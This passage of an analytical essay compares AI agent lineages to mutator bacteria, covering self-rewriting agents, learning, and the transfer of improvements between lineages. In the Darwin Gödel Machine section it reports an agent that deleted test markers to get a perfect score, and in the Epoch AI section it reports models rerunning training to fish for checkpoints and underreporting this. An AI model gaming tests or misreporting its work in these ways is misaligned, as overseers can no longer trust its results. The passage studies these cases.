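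Testing has an economy of scale that mutators lack, because the developer tests 100 changes once and every later copy benefits. With 10,000 released copies, an expected gain of 6.3% amounts to about 630 extra copies in the next generation. That gain alone exceeds the resources spent on testing if each test uses less than about six copies' worth, and later generations also benefit from the improvement.

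Further testing brings diminishing returns. In the example, 200 tests find the improvement 87% of the time and 300 find it 95% of the time. Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion in a mathematical model of agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the best. More variants always speed up adaptation, but the gain grows at best with the logarithm of their number, so going from 10 variants to 100 roughly doubles it. On hard problems the gain levels off. If search uses up resources, the best number of variants is higher when search needs few resources, the problem is easy or the agents learn poorly by other means.

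All this assumes a perfect test. Suppose instead that the test passes 5% of harmful changes and every useful one. On average, 1.5 of the 30 harmful changes in the list then pass for each useful one. A lineage that adopts a passing change at random has an expected fitness of 0.98, which is worse than leaving the agent alone. For adoption to improve expected fitness, the test must pass fewer than one in 30 harmful changes.

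Repeating the test helps if its errors are independent. A second test then cuts the pass rate for harmful changes to 0.25% and raises the expected fitness of an adopted change to about 1.086. If the evaluator is wrong in the same way every time, repetition does nothing. Foresight also helps, by raising the share of proposals that are useful. If that share is 10% instead of 1%, the original test passes only about one harmful change for every seven useful ones. A lineage can therefore manage with a rough test if its proposals are good, or with blind proposals if its test is very accurate.

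### Agents that rewrite their own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the Gödel machine's aim but replaced proof with testing. They began with one coding agent, a fixed language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and changing files. Over 80 iterations, the system chose parents from an archive. For each parent, another language model read the record of a task the parent had failed and suggested one general improvement. The parent then wrote that improvement into its own code to create a new agent.

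In the main experiment, each new agent was first tested on ten tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. Agents that could still edit code went on to 50 more tasks, and the best of them to a further 140. Every agent that could still edit code entered the archive, however low its score, and the others were deleted.

The chance that the system picks an agent as a parent is proportional to

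1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

where *α* is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth gets 0.047. Once the stronger agent has ten working offspring, its weight falls to 0.045, so the weaker one becomes slightly more likely to be picked. The rule favors good agents without abandoning the rest.

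The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included editing files with finer control and making several attempts at a task before choosing among them.

A language model chose each change for a reason, but only 51.3% of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. An *E. coli* mutator harms far fewer of its offspring, since about 95% of its daughter cells carry no new mutation. An agent lineage that released every edit without testing would lose nearly half of each generation. In the experiment, the failures mainly wasted time and money. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

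Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part changed:

| Version | Which agent gets edited | Best SWE-bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any agent in the archive, by weighted chance | 50.0% |
| Greedy | The best agent so far | 39.7% |
| Fixed editor | Any agent in the archive, but the first agent writes every edit | 39.0% |
| No archive | The latest agent that still works | 23.0% |

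The version without an archive comes closest to a single lineage of mutators. Whenever an edit made the agent worse but left it working, every later agent inherited the damage, and the version's score hardly rose overall. The greedy version avoided this but still fell short of the full system. Two ancestors of the full system's best agent scored lower than their parents, and a greedy search would have dropped them. The smaller gaps could partly reflect luck, because such expensive runs are hard to repeat.

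These results support variety during the search, but not unfaithful copying. The archive stores every ancestor exactly, so the system can keep mediocre agents and still return to an earlier one if a branch fails. Test scores can still be misleading. In a side experiment meant to stop agents from inventing the results of tool calls, one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on.

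Later systems also let selection act on how agents change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. A mutator gene spreads only by hitchhiking, but this system is designed to favor agents that produce good offspring. Whether that favors frequent change depends on how often the changes help. Hyperagents, another 2026 system, also makes the procedure for self-modification editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*. Changes to that procedure can then pass to later agents.

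### How many improvements were real?

The AIDE² system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about which agents become parents. It always edits the best agent so far and replaces it only if the rewrite scores higher on hidden tests. In an eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent's code and accepted seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that engineers had developed over two years.

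The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of improvement by itself. Suppose all 100 agents, the original and 99 rewrites, were equally good and their grades differed only by luck. The second would have a one-in-two chance of setting a new record, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 is about 4.2, so chance alone would produce about four accepted rewrites on average. The main run accepted seven, and two further runs accepted two and four.

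Better evidence comes from tests that played no part in choosing the rewrites. On ALE-Bench, which uses problems from programming contests, the average score rose from 1,536 for the original agent to 1,790 for the final one, while the human-engineered agent scored 1,511. On a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection tests, the score rose from 0.262 to 0.793, while the human-engineered agent scored 0.404. These gains are too large to be explained by luck in selection. The benefit of the last two accepted rewrites is less certain. Between the 47th rewrite and the 85th, only the ALE-Bench score clearly improved, and two of the other three scores fell slightly.

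Srikanth and colleagues warn that one lucky grade can make a change that isn't an improvement look like one and lead all later versions to build on it. This is the 5% problem from the example, made worse because the mistake is inherited. They also tested whether an improved agent was better at running the improvement process. After three runs each, agents rewritten under its direction averaged a grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 under the human-engineered agent, so the result was inconclusive.

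A carefully tested lineage can also accumulate useless changes. The final AIDE² agent contains a rule for avoiding solutions that scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. They cannot tell which of the agent's other parts matter and which are leftovers. The agent also improved in a way that the grade did not measure. On a separate set of programming tasks, the share of cases in which it raised its measured score without a matching improvement in real use fell from 55% to 32%. Testing controls the traits it measures, but other traits may change along with them, for better or worse.

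### How far current foresight reaches

The programs in these experiments improved existing agents. Inventing a new method takes more foresight, and the research group Epoch AI has tested whether models can do it. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the group asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. In the paper's technique, which people developed, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each of the two models had 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

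OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from methods the model had already learned. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and one wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups mentioned the reruns only in passing or not at all.

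Reruns like these make a noisy test much weaker. If a useless change has a 5% chance of looking good in any one run, it has a 64% chance of looking good at least once in 20. A lineage that lets its agents choose which results to report could therefore adopt many useless changes.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training but also fell short of its result, so carrying out a good idea was evidently hard for them too. But the study covers only one technique, and its findings may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

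AI search can do more when it has a better test, as in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Lo and Zhao report that about 10,000 agents tried different approaches, shared partial results and built on the promising ones for 88 hours. The system then spent 17 hours writing the proof in a form that a computer could check. A proof checker rejects any invalid step, however plausible it looks, so the agents could make many mistakes along the way and still produce a valid proof. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly finds that agents make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify but that open-ended research is harder for them.

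### Must a search for something new be blind?

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that even a search guided by foresight must be at least partly blind. Once searchers reach the limits of existing knowledge, they cannot know which step will succeed, so they have to take some steps blindly, and selection keeps the ones that work. On this view, apparent foresight is the stored result of earlier trials. Campbell called a step blind if it was chosen without knowledge of its outcome, even if the choice was not random.

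The argument seems to fit language models well, because they learn from a record of what people have already tried. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI agents stray from that record. They gave six agents six machine-learning tasks, with and without human papers and code, and allowed each of the 72 combinations up to 24 hours and ten attempts. For each task, they broke published human methods into components, recorded the options people had used for each component, and described the agents' methods in the same terms.

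About 45% of the agents' methods matched a human design in every recorded component, and another 28% differed in just one. Agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of the 72 combinations, mostly by recombining familiar parts. Only 23 methods (3.2%) did not fit the human pattern of components at all, and none of them ranked in the top quarter for its task. If such methods were as good as the rest and independent of one another, the chance of that would be 0.75^23, about 0.1%.

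This supports Campbell's view that guidance weakens as a search moves away from what is known. It is weaker evidence that departures from human designs are bad in themselves. MLEvolve strayed furthest from human designs and had the worst overall results, but it was also the only agent without internet access. On one of the two forecasting tasks, the best method differed from the nearest human one in three components. Ten attempts also leave little room for the kind of search Campbell had in mind, in which most trials fail.

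Campbell's claim is most convincing if blindness comes in degrees. Knowledge often helps with unfamiliar problems, as when AIDE²'s improvements carried over to weather forecasting. An engineer may not know whether a new idea will work but can still rule out thousands of worse ones. Some uncertainty remains about the ideas that are left, and the choice among them is blind to that extent.

Faithful lineages need not lose even if Campbell is entirely right. In the example with 100 possible changes, the developer picked every change blindly and still gained from testing, while the released copies stayed exact. Campbell stressed that living things find substitutes for dangerous trials. An animal that can see a cliff does not have to discover it by falling, and a person can try out a plan in thought. Trial copies give an AI lineage another such substitute. The mutator argument needs blind search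 and unfaithful copying to go together, as they do in bacteria, but a developer can search blindly for changes to software and still copy it faithfully.

They are hardest to separate when no private test resembles the conditions that released copies will face. A new sales agent may do well with simulated customers but badly with real ones. The developer can then test in the field by releasing 10,000 agents, with 100 altered and the rest unchanged. In the example, the harmful changes would reduce output by about three copies' worth, compared with about 300 if all 10,000 agents varied. After comparing the results, the developer can restore the failed agents from the original and copy the most successful one.

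A field trial works only if its results arrive in time and its failures are tolerable. One altered agent that empties a customer's bank account may do more harm than the whole trial did good. If conditions change faster than anyone can compare the results, the winner of the last trial may already be out of date. Kruijssen's swarm does best in such an environment, because its members differ before anyone knows which the next change will favor.

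## Adapting by learning instead of by selection

Premise 3 of the mutator argument is that lineages adapt mainly through selection among variants. Bacteria adapt this way, since a cell that takes up sugar slowly does so all its life. But an AI agent that does a job badly can often learn to do it better. If other lineages can learn what one lineage found by luck, that lineage loses its lead, and whatever made it vary spreads less.

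How learning affects later generations depends on what a new copy receives. A rat that learns its way through a maze doesn't pass that knowledge on to its pups. Similarly, a new copy of an agent starts without what the old one learned if the developer deletes the old one's notes.

Learning can still affect later generations through the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. Animals that can learn a useful behavior survive and breed, and selection then favors any mutation that makes the behavior quicker to learn or present from birth. The behavior can become innate even though nothing an animal learns enters its genes.

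With inherited learning, by contrast, the improvement itself passes to later copies. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance and do not think genes work this way, but it is routine in software. A developer who trains a model and copies its weights also copies what the model learned. Estep (2026) notes in *Instrumental succession* that animals keep learned and innate knowledge separate, but AI systems need not. Estep also doubts that AI currently provides much for natural selection to act on, because selection usually relies on large populations, regular new variation and differences in survival.

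### How learning can guide selection

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) used a simulation to show how large the Baldwin effect could be. Each simulated organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene could make its connection present, make it absent, or leave it for the organism to set by learning. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) possible networks was useful. A network with 19 correct connections did no better than one with none, so selection could not build the useful network step by step.

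The population had 1,000 organisms. On average, a quarter of their genes were correct at the start, a quarter were wrong and half were open. Each organism had up to 1,000 tries at setting its open connections at random, and stopped if it found the good network. An organism with even one wrong gene could never succeed. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the fitness of an organism that succeeded on try *g* as

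1 + 19 × (1 − *g*/1000).

An organism had a fitness of 20 if it was born with the good network, 18.1 if it found the network on the 100th try, and 1 if it never found it. Fitter organisms were more likely to become parents, and each child combined genes from two parents. Children did not inherit the settings their parents had found, and there was no mutation.

About 3 of the 1,000 starting organisms would have had no wrong genes, since 0.75^20 is about 0.3%. One with ten correct genes and ten open ones had 1,024 combinations to search and a 62% chance of finding the right one in 1,000 tries. Organisms like this left many more offspring than the rest, so the wrong genes soon disappeared. Without learning, the simulated organisms never solved the problem.

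Fontanari and Santos object that this shows only that selection favors the ability to learn. For the good network to become innate, the open genes must disappear too, and in the original simulation many remained. They therefore ran the model until every organism had the same genes. The fully correct set of genes took over in 16.7% of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimate that without learning this would have happened in about one run in ten million.

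The Baldwin effect therefore occurs in this model, but in most runs at least one gene stayed open or wrong permanently. This happens because, as Hinton and Nowlan had noticed, an organism with one open gene needs only two tries on average, so its fitness is about 19.96 instead of 20 and selection against it is very weak. Selection gets even weaker as learning gets easier, and Fontanari and Santos found that the innate solution was most likely to take over when organisms had only about 250 tries.

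### How learning can hide differences

Biologists call this weakening of selection the hiding effect. According to *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, by Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, learning weakens selection if it raises the fitness of less fit individuals by a larger proportion than that of fitter ones, and strengthens selection if fitter individuals gain proportionally more.

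Suppose two agents would have fitnesses of 1 and 2 without learning. If learning adds 1 to each, they end up at 2 and 3, and the stronger agent's lead shrinks from 100% to 50%. If learning doubles both, the lead stays at 100%. If it adds 1 to the weaker agent and 4 to the stronger, they end up at 2 and 6, and the lead grows to 200%.

So a lucky change can lose or gain value when everyone learns. If an agent happens to acquire a way to search files faster, it loses its lead once its rivals learn to search just as fast. But an agent that starts taking better notes by chance may pull further ahead, because it learns more from each day's work.

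*The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004) found both effects in fruit flies. The researchers offered flies two places to lay eggs, one flavored with orange and one with pineapple, and bred each line only from the eggs laid on one flavor. In half of the lines, the other flavor first contained bitter quinine for three hours, so the flies could learn to avoid it. The researchers removed the quinine and collected eggs several hours later.

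The chance to learn led to a stronger innate preference for pineapple in the lines bred from pineapple eggs, but a weaker innate preference for orange in the lines bred from orange eggs. After 46 generations, the pineapple lines that could learn laid 45–52% of their eggs on pineapple in tests without quinine, compared with 41–43% for those that could not. These figures are rough because an insecticide accident had wiped out many of the original lines, leaving only four of each kind. Still, the two flavors gave opposite results in flies from the same stock, so whether learning speeds up or slows down evolution can depend on details that are hard to foresee.

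The drawbacks of learning also affect selection. Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, lists the energy it takes, the time an individual spends performing badly and the harm done by mistakes. At first, selection favors individuals that can learn a useful behavior. Once all of them can, it favors those that need to learn least, because these drawbacks affect them less. If learning has no drawbacks, this second pressure disappears and the behavior can stay learned forever. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* gives the example of an animal that may die because it is slow to learn to walk, which creates selection for genes that speed up the learning.

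Inherited learning avoids most of this loss. Suppose each of 10,000 agents spends 5% of its working life learning the same job. Together they lose the output of 500 agents. If one agent learns the job and the developer copies its learned state directly, the lineage loses only 5% of one agent's output, and it doesn't have to wait for selection to make the skill innate. An animal could not easily do the same, even if its body could rewrite its genes. As Hinton and Nowlan point out, it would have to work out which genes would produce the behavior it had learned.

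### Selection, inherited learning and search compared

Lo and Zhao model how fast a population adapts by selection alone, with inherited learning, and with a search that the agents direct themselves. Individuals choose between two actions. In each generation only one action pays off, the same one for everyone. Individuals that chose it have *m* offspring each, and the others have none.

Let *p* be the probability that the first action pays off, and let *f* be the share of a lineage that chooses it. The lineage then multiplies by *mf* in generations when the first action pays off and by *m*(1 − *f*) when the second does. Because growth multiplies over time, what counts in the long run is the average logarithm of growth:

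log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

This is highest when *f* equals *p*. A lineage that puts everyone on the likelier action dies out the first time the other one pays off. Any other *f* costs the lineage some growth, and Lo and Zhao call the loss growth regret:

*R* = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

This formula is also called relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Near the best behavior, regret grows with the square of the distance from it, so halving the distance removes about three quarters of the regret.

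Now suppose the environment shifts, and *p* rises from 0.40 to 0.60. Nearly everyone belongs to a lineage that still chooses the first action 40% of the time. One individual in 10,000 belongs to another lineage that already chooses it 60% of the time. This adapted lineage has a growth advantage of

Δ = 0.6 log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.6) = 0.081,

or about 8% per generation.

With selection alone, neither lineage changes its behavior, so the population adapts only as the adapted lineage spreads. At 8% per generation, that lineage takes about 114 generations to reach half the population and about 27 more to reach 90%, when the population's regret has fallen to roughly 1% of its starting value. The total of about 141 generations is close to the average of 145 in Lo and Zhao's simulations.

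With inherited learning, the old lineage changes too. In each generation it closes a fraction *λ* of the distance between its behavior and the best one:

*f*ₜ₊₁ = *f*ₜ + *λ*(*p* − *f*ₜ).

If *λ* is 0.10, the distance shrinks by 10% each generation, from 0.20 to 0.18 to 0.162. After 22 generations it is about a tenth of what it was, which again leaves about 1% of the regret, and the population doesn't have to wait for a rare lineage to become common.

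With self-directed search, the old lineage also makes *n* variants of itself each generation. Each variant closes a random fraction of the remaining distance, up to one half in the main example. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. The search speeds up the decline in regret by 2*G*, where *G* is the average amount by which the best variant reduces the logarithm of the distance.

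| | Long-run rate at which regret falls | Rate in the example | Generations until 1% of regret is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2Δ | 0.162 | 145 |
| Inherited learning | −2 log(1 − *λ*) | 0.211 | 22 |
| Self-directed search, one variant | −2 log(1 − *λ*) + 2*G* | 0.824 | 6.2 |

Comparing the first two rates gives the condition under which learning outpaces selection in the long run:

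*λ* > 1 − e^(−Δ).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.078, so a learning rate of 0.10 is only just high enough. Learning is far ahead in the last column mainly because the adapted lineage starts out rare, and selection takes about 114 of its 145 generations to make it common.

The figure for search is a best case because the model assumes that every variant moves in the right direction. This assumption explains why even one variant per generation, which gives the evaluator nothing to choose between, shortens the time from 22 generations to 6.2. Ten variants per generation shorten it only a little more, to 3.9. Real changes are much less reliable, as the many failed rewrites in the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² showed. A faulty evaluator would also make the search move quickly toward the wrong behavior.

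### Why learning leaves less to hitchhike on

A mutator gene can hitchhike on a useful mutation only if the mutation's advantage lasts, and learning can remove that advantage. Lo and Zhao do not show this for mutators, because their model includes no mutation and no lineage with a modifier. The argument that follows is an inference from their example.

Suppose the adapted lineage got its behavior from a lucky mutation and also carries a mutator gene. With selection alone, the lineage takes over and brings the gene with it. With a learning rate of 0.10, its advantage falls from 8.1% to 6.5% after one generation and to about 1% after ten. The advantages in all generations add up to about 0.43, so the lineage grows by a factor of e^0.43, or about 1.5, relative to the rest. Its share rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000 and then stops growing. If it also carried a mutational load of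 1%, as mutators in the LTEE do, the load would cancel the gain within about 43 generations.

Slow learning can delay adaptation. With a learning rate of 0.01, the population needs 223 generations to remove 99% of its regret through learning and selection together, compared with 145 through selection alone. The old lineage improves slowly, but fast enough to erode the adapted lineage's lead before that lineage becomes common. By the same calculation, the adapted lineage levels off at about 0.6% of the population. Even learning that is too weak to be a good way of adapting can therefore stop a hitchhiking gene from spreading.

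However, the hiding effect is inevitable in this model because the adapted lineage already has the best behavior and learning can help only its rivals. Real agents with a lucky change would keep learning too, and Paenke and colleagues' rule implies that their lead would grow if they gained proportionally more than their rivals.

The inference also fails if rivals cannot learn the improvement. An agent might gain a new kind of memory that rivals could not match by practicing with the old kind. If learning closed most of the gap but left the lucky lineage with a lasting 1% advantage, the lineage would still spread from 1 in 10,000 to half the population, but in about 920 generations instead of 114. A mutational load of 1% would cancel that advantage. So learning weakens premise 3 most when competing agents differ in skills that any of them could learn.

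### How well current agents learn at work

In most recent work on learning in deployed agents, the model's weights stay frozen and the agent stores what it learns in notes, skills or other files. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents can learn this way from the feedback they get during ordinary work. The stored experience was also useful to other models, so a lineage can keep it when a new model replaces the old one.

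But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests this with 120 professional tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next and can keep its memory throughout. With one chance to revise failed work after feedback, the best of 17 systems, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks. The chance to revise raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

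These scores do not measure the learning rate in Lo and Zhao's model. An agent that learns well can still fail because the work is too hard, and revising one assignment may not help it with the next. But the small gain from feedback suggests that agents often fail to correct their work even after someone tells them what is wrong.

There is also a lot for agents to learn. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) draws on hundreds of records of IBM's CUGA agent and another agent at work. Few of the failures came from missing knowledge. For example, an agent knew how to call a service but paged through the results incorrectly. Such mistakes recur, so notes about them could help. The right amount to remember depended on the model, and condensing the notes into a checklist lost most of their value.

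With inherited learning, *λ* combines how much an agent learns with how much of that learning reaches the next copy. An agent that closes 20% of the distance in a generation but passes on only a third of its progress has a *λ* of about 0.07. In the example, that is too low to outpace selection in the long run, although learning would still reach 1% of the regret sooner because the adapted lineage starts out so rare.

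The comparison also counts generations, which may differ greatly in length. Retraining a model can take months, while copying the better of two existing agents can take minutes. If a round of learning took ten times as long as a round of selection, the 22 rounds of learning in the example would take as long as 220 rounds of selection, and selection would finish first. Updating a file of notes is much quicker than retraining, so the difference in length matters mainly for improvements that require changing the weights.

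Learning also requires feedback. In a footnote, Hinton and Nowlan admit that their organisms must be able to recognize the good network when they find it. Test environments for agents usually provide a clear pass or fail, but *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* notes that records of real work rarely do. Selection can work without this feedback. Suppose some investment agents hold large reserves against a crash that comes once in 20 years. In ordinary years, the other agents get no feedback that would teach them to do the same, and those that the crash bankrupts learn too late. The agents with reserves survive and can be copied, even if nobody knows why they survived. Where feedback is this rare, premise 3 may well hold.

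### How learning makes copies differ

Learning can also create variation. *Continual Learning Exam* describes an agent's learning with the equation

(*θ*ₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*ₙ(*θ*ₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ),

where *θ* is the agent's weights, *s* is its stored memory and skills, *e* is its experience and *U* is its way of learning. Two exact copies start with the same *θ*, *s* and *U*. Once they have different experiences, they become different agents, even if their weights stay frozen and nobody makes a copying error.

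How far they diverge depends on whether they face the same problem. Suppose two copies from Lo and Zhao's old lineage, which both choose the first action 40% of the time, enter different markets. The best share is 60% in the first market and 20% in the second. With a learning rate of 0.10, the copies will be at about 53% and 27% after ten rounds. But if two agents start at 30% and 50% and both enter the first market, learning shrinks the difference between them from 20 percentage points to 7.

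Chance can also make copies learn different things, especially early on. Suppose 60% of customers like a certain sales pitch. An agent that estimates this from ten customers will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, so two copies can reach opposite conclusions about whether most customers like it. After 1,000 customers each, the typical error is about 1.5 points, and the copies will nearly always agree. Copies that stop looking for evidence after a misleading early sample may never correct the mistake.

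Most of these learned differences reflect something the copy has met in its work, and a copy changes less as it gets closer to the best behavior for its conditions. A mutator, by contrast, keeps making errors at the same rate even when its cells are already well adapted. But selection can still act on learned differences. If a company runs 1,000 agents for a month and then makes all new copies from the one that earned most, together with its memory, it is selecting among variants that learning produced. The new copies inherit that agent's useful skills along with any bad habits it picked up, and training can change goals as well as skills.

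A developer who wants every copy to stay the same can delete what each one learns, but then later copies can't inherit it. Letting the copies share one memory also keeps them alike, but a lesson from one job can then be applied where it does harm. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that learns a rule for fixing errors at the limits of a range. Through a shared memory, that rule can enter the agent's instructions for an unrelated problem, such as sorting. The more varied the copies' work, the more a shared memory has to record where each lesson applies.

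## Whether an AI's improvements stay within its own lineage

A shared memory can carry a lesson to agents that do not descend from the one that learned it. Biologists call this kind of spread between lineages horizontal transfer. It could undermine premise 5 of the mutator argument, that an improvement stays with the lineage that found it. If faithful lineages can take an improvement without the tendency to vary that produced it, they may benefit from discoveries that variable lineages make.

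### What genetic exchange does to mutators

Bacteria reproduce asexually, but many also exchange DNA, either by passing it to another cell through direct contact (conjugation) or by taking up loose DNA from their surroundings (transformation). In *Mutators and Sex in Bacteria*, Tenaillon, Le Nagard and colleagues (2000) simulated adapting populations and found that even rare exchanges like these can greatly reduce selection for mutators.

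How much a mutator gene benefits from a useful mutation depends on how long the two stay together. Without recombination, a single useful mutation can carry the gene through the whole population. With free recombination, each generation has a one-in-two chance of separating them, so they stay together for only about two generations on average (Galeota-Sprung 2020, in *The Evolution of Genetic Systems*). The useful mutation can then spread without the gene. *Evolutionary Significance of Fungal Hypermutators* describes this outcome in sexual populations of fungi, where a useful mutation caused by a mutator can help the population adapt while the mutator itself declines.

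Experiments support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. In the yeast experiment by Raynes and colleagues, the sexual populations began with the mutator gene at a frequency of about 50%, as did the asexual diploid populations in which mutators became more common. After every three days of growth, or roughly 30 generations, the researchers made the cells form spores, killed those that did not, and let the spores mate at random. The mutator gene fell toward zero in every sexual population within 150 generations. The estimated selection against it was about 7% per generation, compared with 2.3% in its favor in the asexual diploids.

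However, yeast spores are haploid, so they have no second copy of each gene to mask harmful mutations. Raynes and colleagues conclude that the mutator's handicap in the sexual populations was large enough to explain its decline even if recombination had no effect. The missing repair gene may also harm spore formation directly. Sniegowski (2017), who worked on the experiment, later said in a talk that recombination should suppress mutators but that this had been difficult to demonstrate conclusively.

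*E. coli* has no separate haploid stage, so it allows a cleaner test. Galeota-Sprung used two engineered strains, one of which conjugated about 100 times as often as the other. In each strain, cells without the repair gene *mutL* competed against normal cells, with five populations for each starting share. The cells without *mutL* mutated about 100 times as often as normal cells.

| Mutators at the start | Populations they took over, little exchange | Populations they took over, frequent exchange |
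|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

With little exchange, the mutators that started at 50% of the population took over in only about 80 generations. With frequent exchange they took longer, and in two populations they had still not taken over some 500 generations later. The mutators spread faster with little exchange even though losing *mutL* lowered fitness by about 9% in that strain and had no measurable effect in the strain with frequent exchange.

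Frequent exchange made no difference to a second mutator, which lacked the repair gene *mutS* and took over every population. The gene's position explains why. Conjugation moves DNA in one continuous stretch from a fixed starting point and rarely transfers genes far from that point. In these strains, *mutL* is near a starting point and *mutS* is far from one. So *Mutational Spectrum Drives the Rise of Mutator Bacteria* goes too far in claiming that the rise of mutators depends on the absence of horizontal transfer, since it depends on which genes the transfer reaches.

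Exchanging DNA can separate a mutator gene from a useful mutation in two ways. The mutation can move into a normal cell, or a working repair gene can replace the broken one in an improved cell. Galeota-Sprung compared the two in simulations of 10,000 cells, with 50,000 runs for each setting. Replacing the broken gene was far more effective. When the transferred stretch ended just short of the mutator gene, even very frequent exchange had no visible effect, because a short stretch of DNA rarely contains the useful mutation. Longer stretches that included the mutator gene were less effective than short ones, since they tended to move the gene and its useful mutations together.

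Exchange also seems to keep new mutators from becoming common. *Conservative Sex and the Benefits of Transformation in Streptococcus pneumoniae* (Engelmoer, Donaldson and Rozen, 2013) describes an experiment that kept 16 populations of this bacterium in chemostats for 1,000 generations. Only half of the populations could take up DNA from their surroundings. Three of the eight without this ability accumulated two to eight times as many mutations as the others, a sign that mutators had spread. Engelmoer and colleagues are not certain of the cause, but they see a strong possibility that DNA uptake separates mutator genes from the mutations they produce.

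### What counts as the modifier in AI

In an AI lineage, the modifier is the update policy, the rules and routines that determine how much copies change. Linkage is complete if a successful agent's weights, code, memory and update policy are all copied together. This happens when a company meets growing demand by running more copies of its whole system, or when an agent that contains its own rewriting routine copies all its files to a new machine.

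If the policy of varying the agent consists partly of a company's rules for its engineers, anyone who downloads the weights gets the improvement without those rules. Even if the files include the routine that rewrites the agent, the new owner can switch it off and make exact copies. This is like replacing a broken repair gene in a cell while keeping the cell's improvements.

A rival can also extract the improvement and add it to its own agent. In the bacterial simulations, this kind of separation hardly hindered mutators, because cells exchange stretches of DNA without regard to what is useful. Engineers look for the useful part, so the same mechanism could be a serious obstacle for variable AI lineages.

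### How improvements cross between AI lineages

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The developer collects the teacher's answers to many prompts and adjusts the student's weights until it gives similar answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on text from its own model R1. The students gained some of R1's skill at reasoning without the trial-and-error training that had produced it. Distillation needs only the teacher's output, so keeping the teacher's weights secret does not prevent it. It does not transfer an update policy that consists of company rules, although a student may pick up traits that nobody noticed in the output.

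Merging combines the weights of two models directly. If both descend from the same base model, a developer can calculate what further training changed in one of them and add that change to the other:

*θ*ₘₑᵣ𝓰ₑ𝒹 = *θ*ᵣᵢᵥₐₗ + (*θ*ᵢₘₚᵣₒᵥₑ𝒹 − *θ*base).

Merging works best between closely related models. In models trained separately from the start, the same position in the file usually has a different role, so adding the numbers produces nonsense. Merging is therefore more like sex within a species than gene exchange between distantly related bacteria.

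An adapter stores a change to a model in a separate file. A layer of a language model might contain a square table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. A common kind of adapter leaves these weights unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables, say 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together contain about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Developers can share the file and attach it to other copies of the same base model. The recipient gains one skill and keeps its own way of making changes.

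Code can move between less closely related agents, and *Learning on the Job* found that notes can too. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's discoveries, such as editing files with finer control, were changes to ordinary code. A developer who read that code could reuse it without repeating the search.

A published method conveys only an idea, so the recipient has to rebuild the improvement and may fail, as apparently happened with the two newer models in Epoch AI's test. Publication can also spread the modifier itself. If a company publishes a successful procedure for letting agents rewrite themselves, lineages that copy themselves faithfully may adopt it because they expect it to help. Variability would then spread because of its reputation, without having to hitchhike on the improvements it produces.

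### How long the link has to last

Whether these routes defeat the mutator argument depends on how fast they work compared with the spread of an improvement. Galeota-Sprung gives the standard formula for the growth advantage *s* of a type that goes from a share *p*₀ of the population to a share *p*ₜ in *t* generations:

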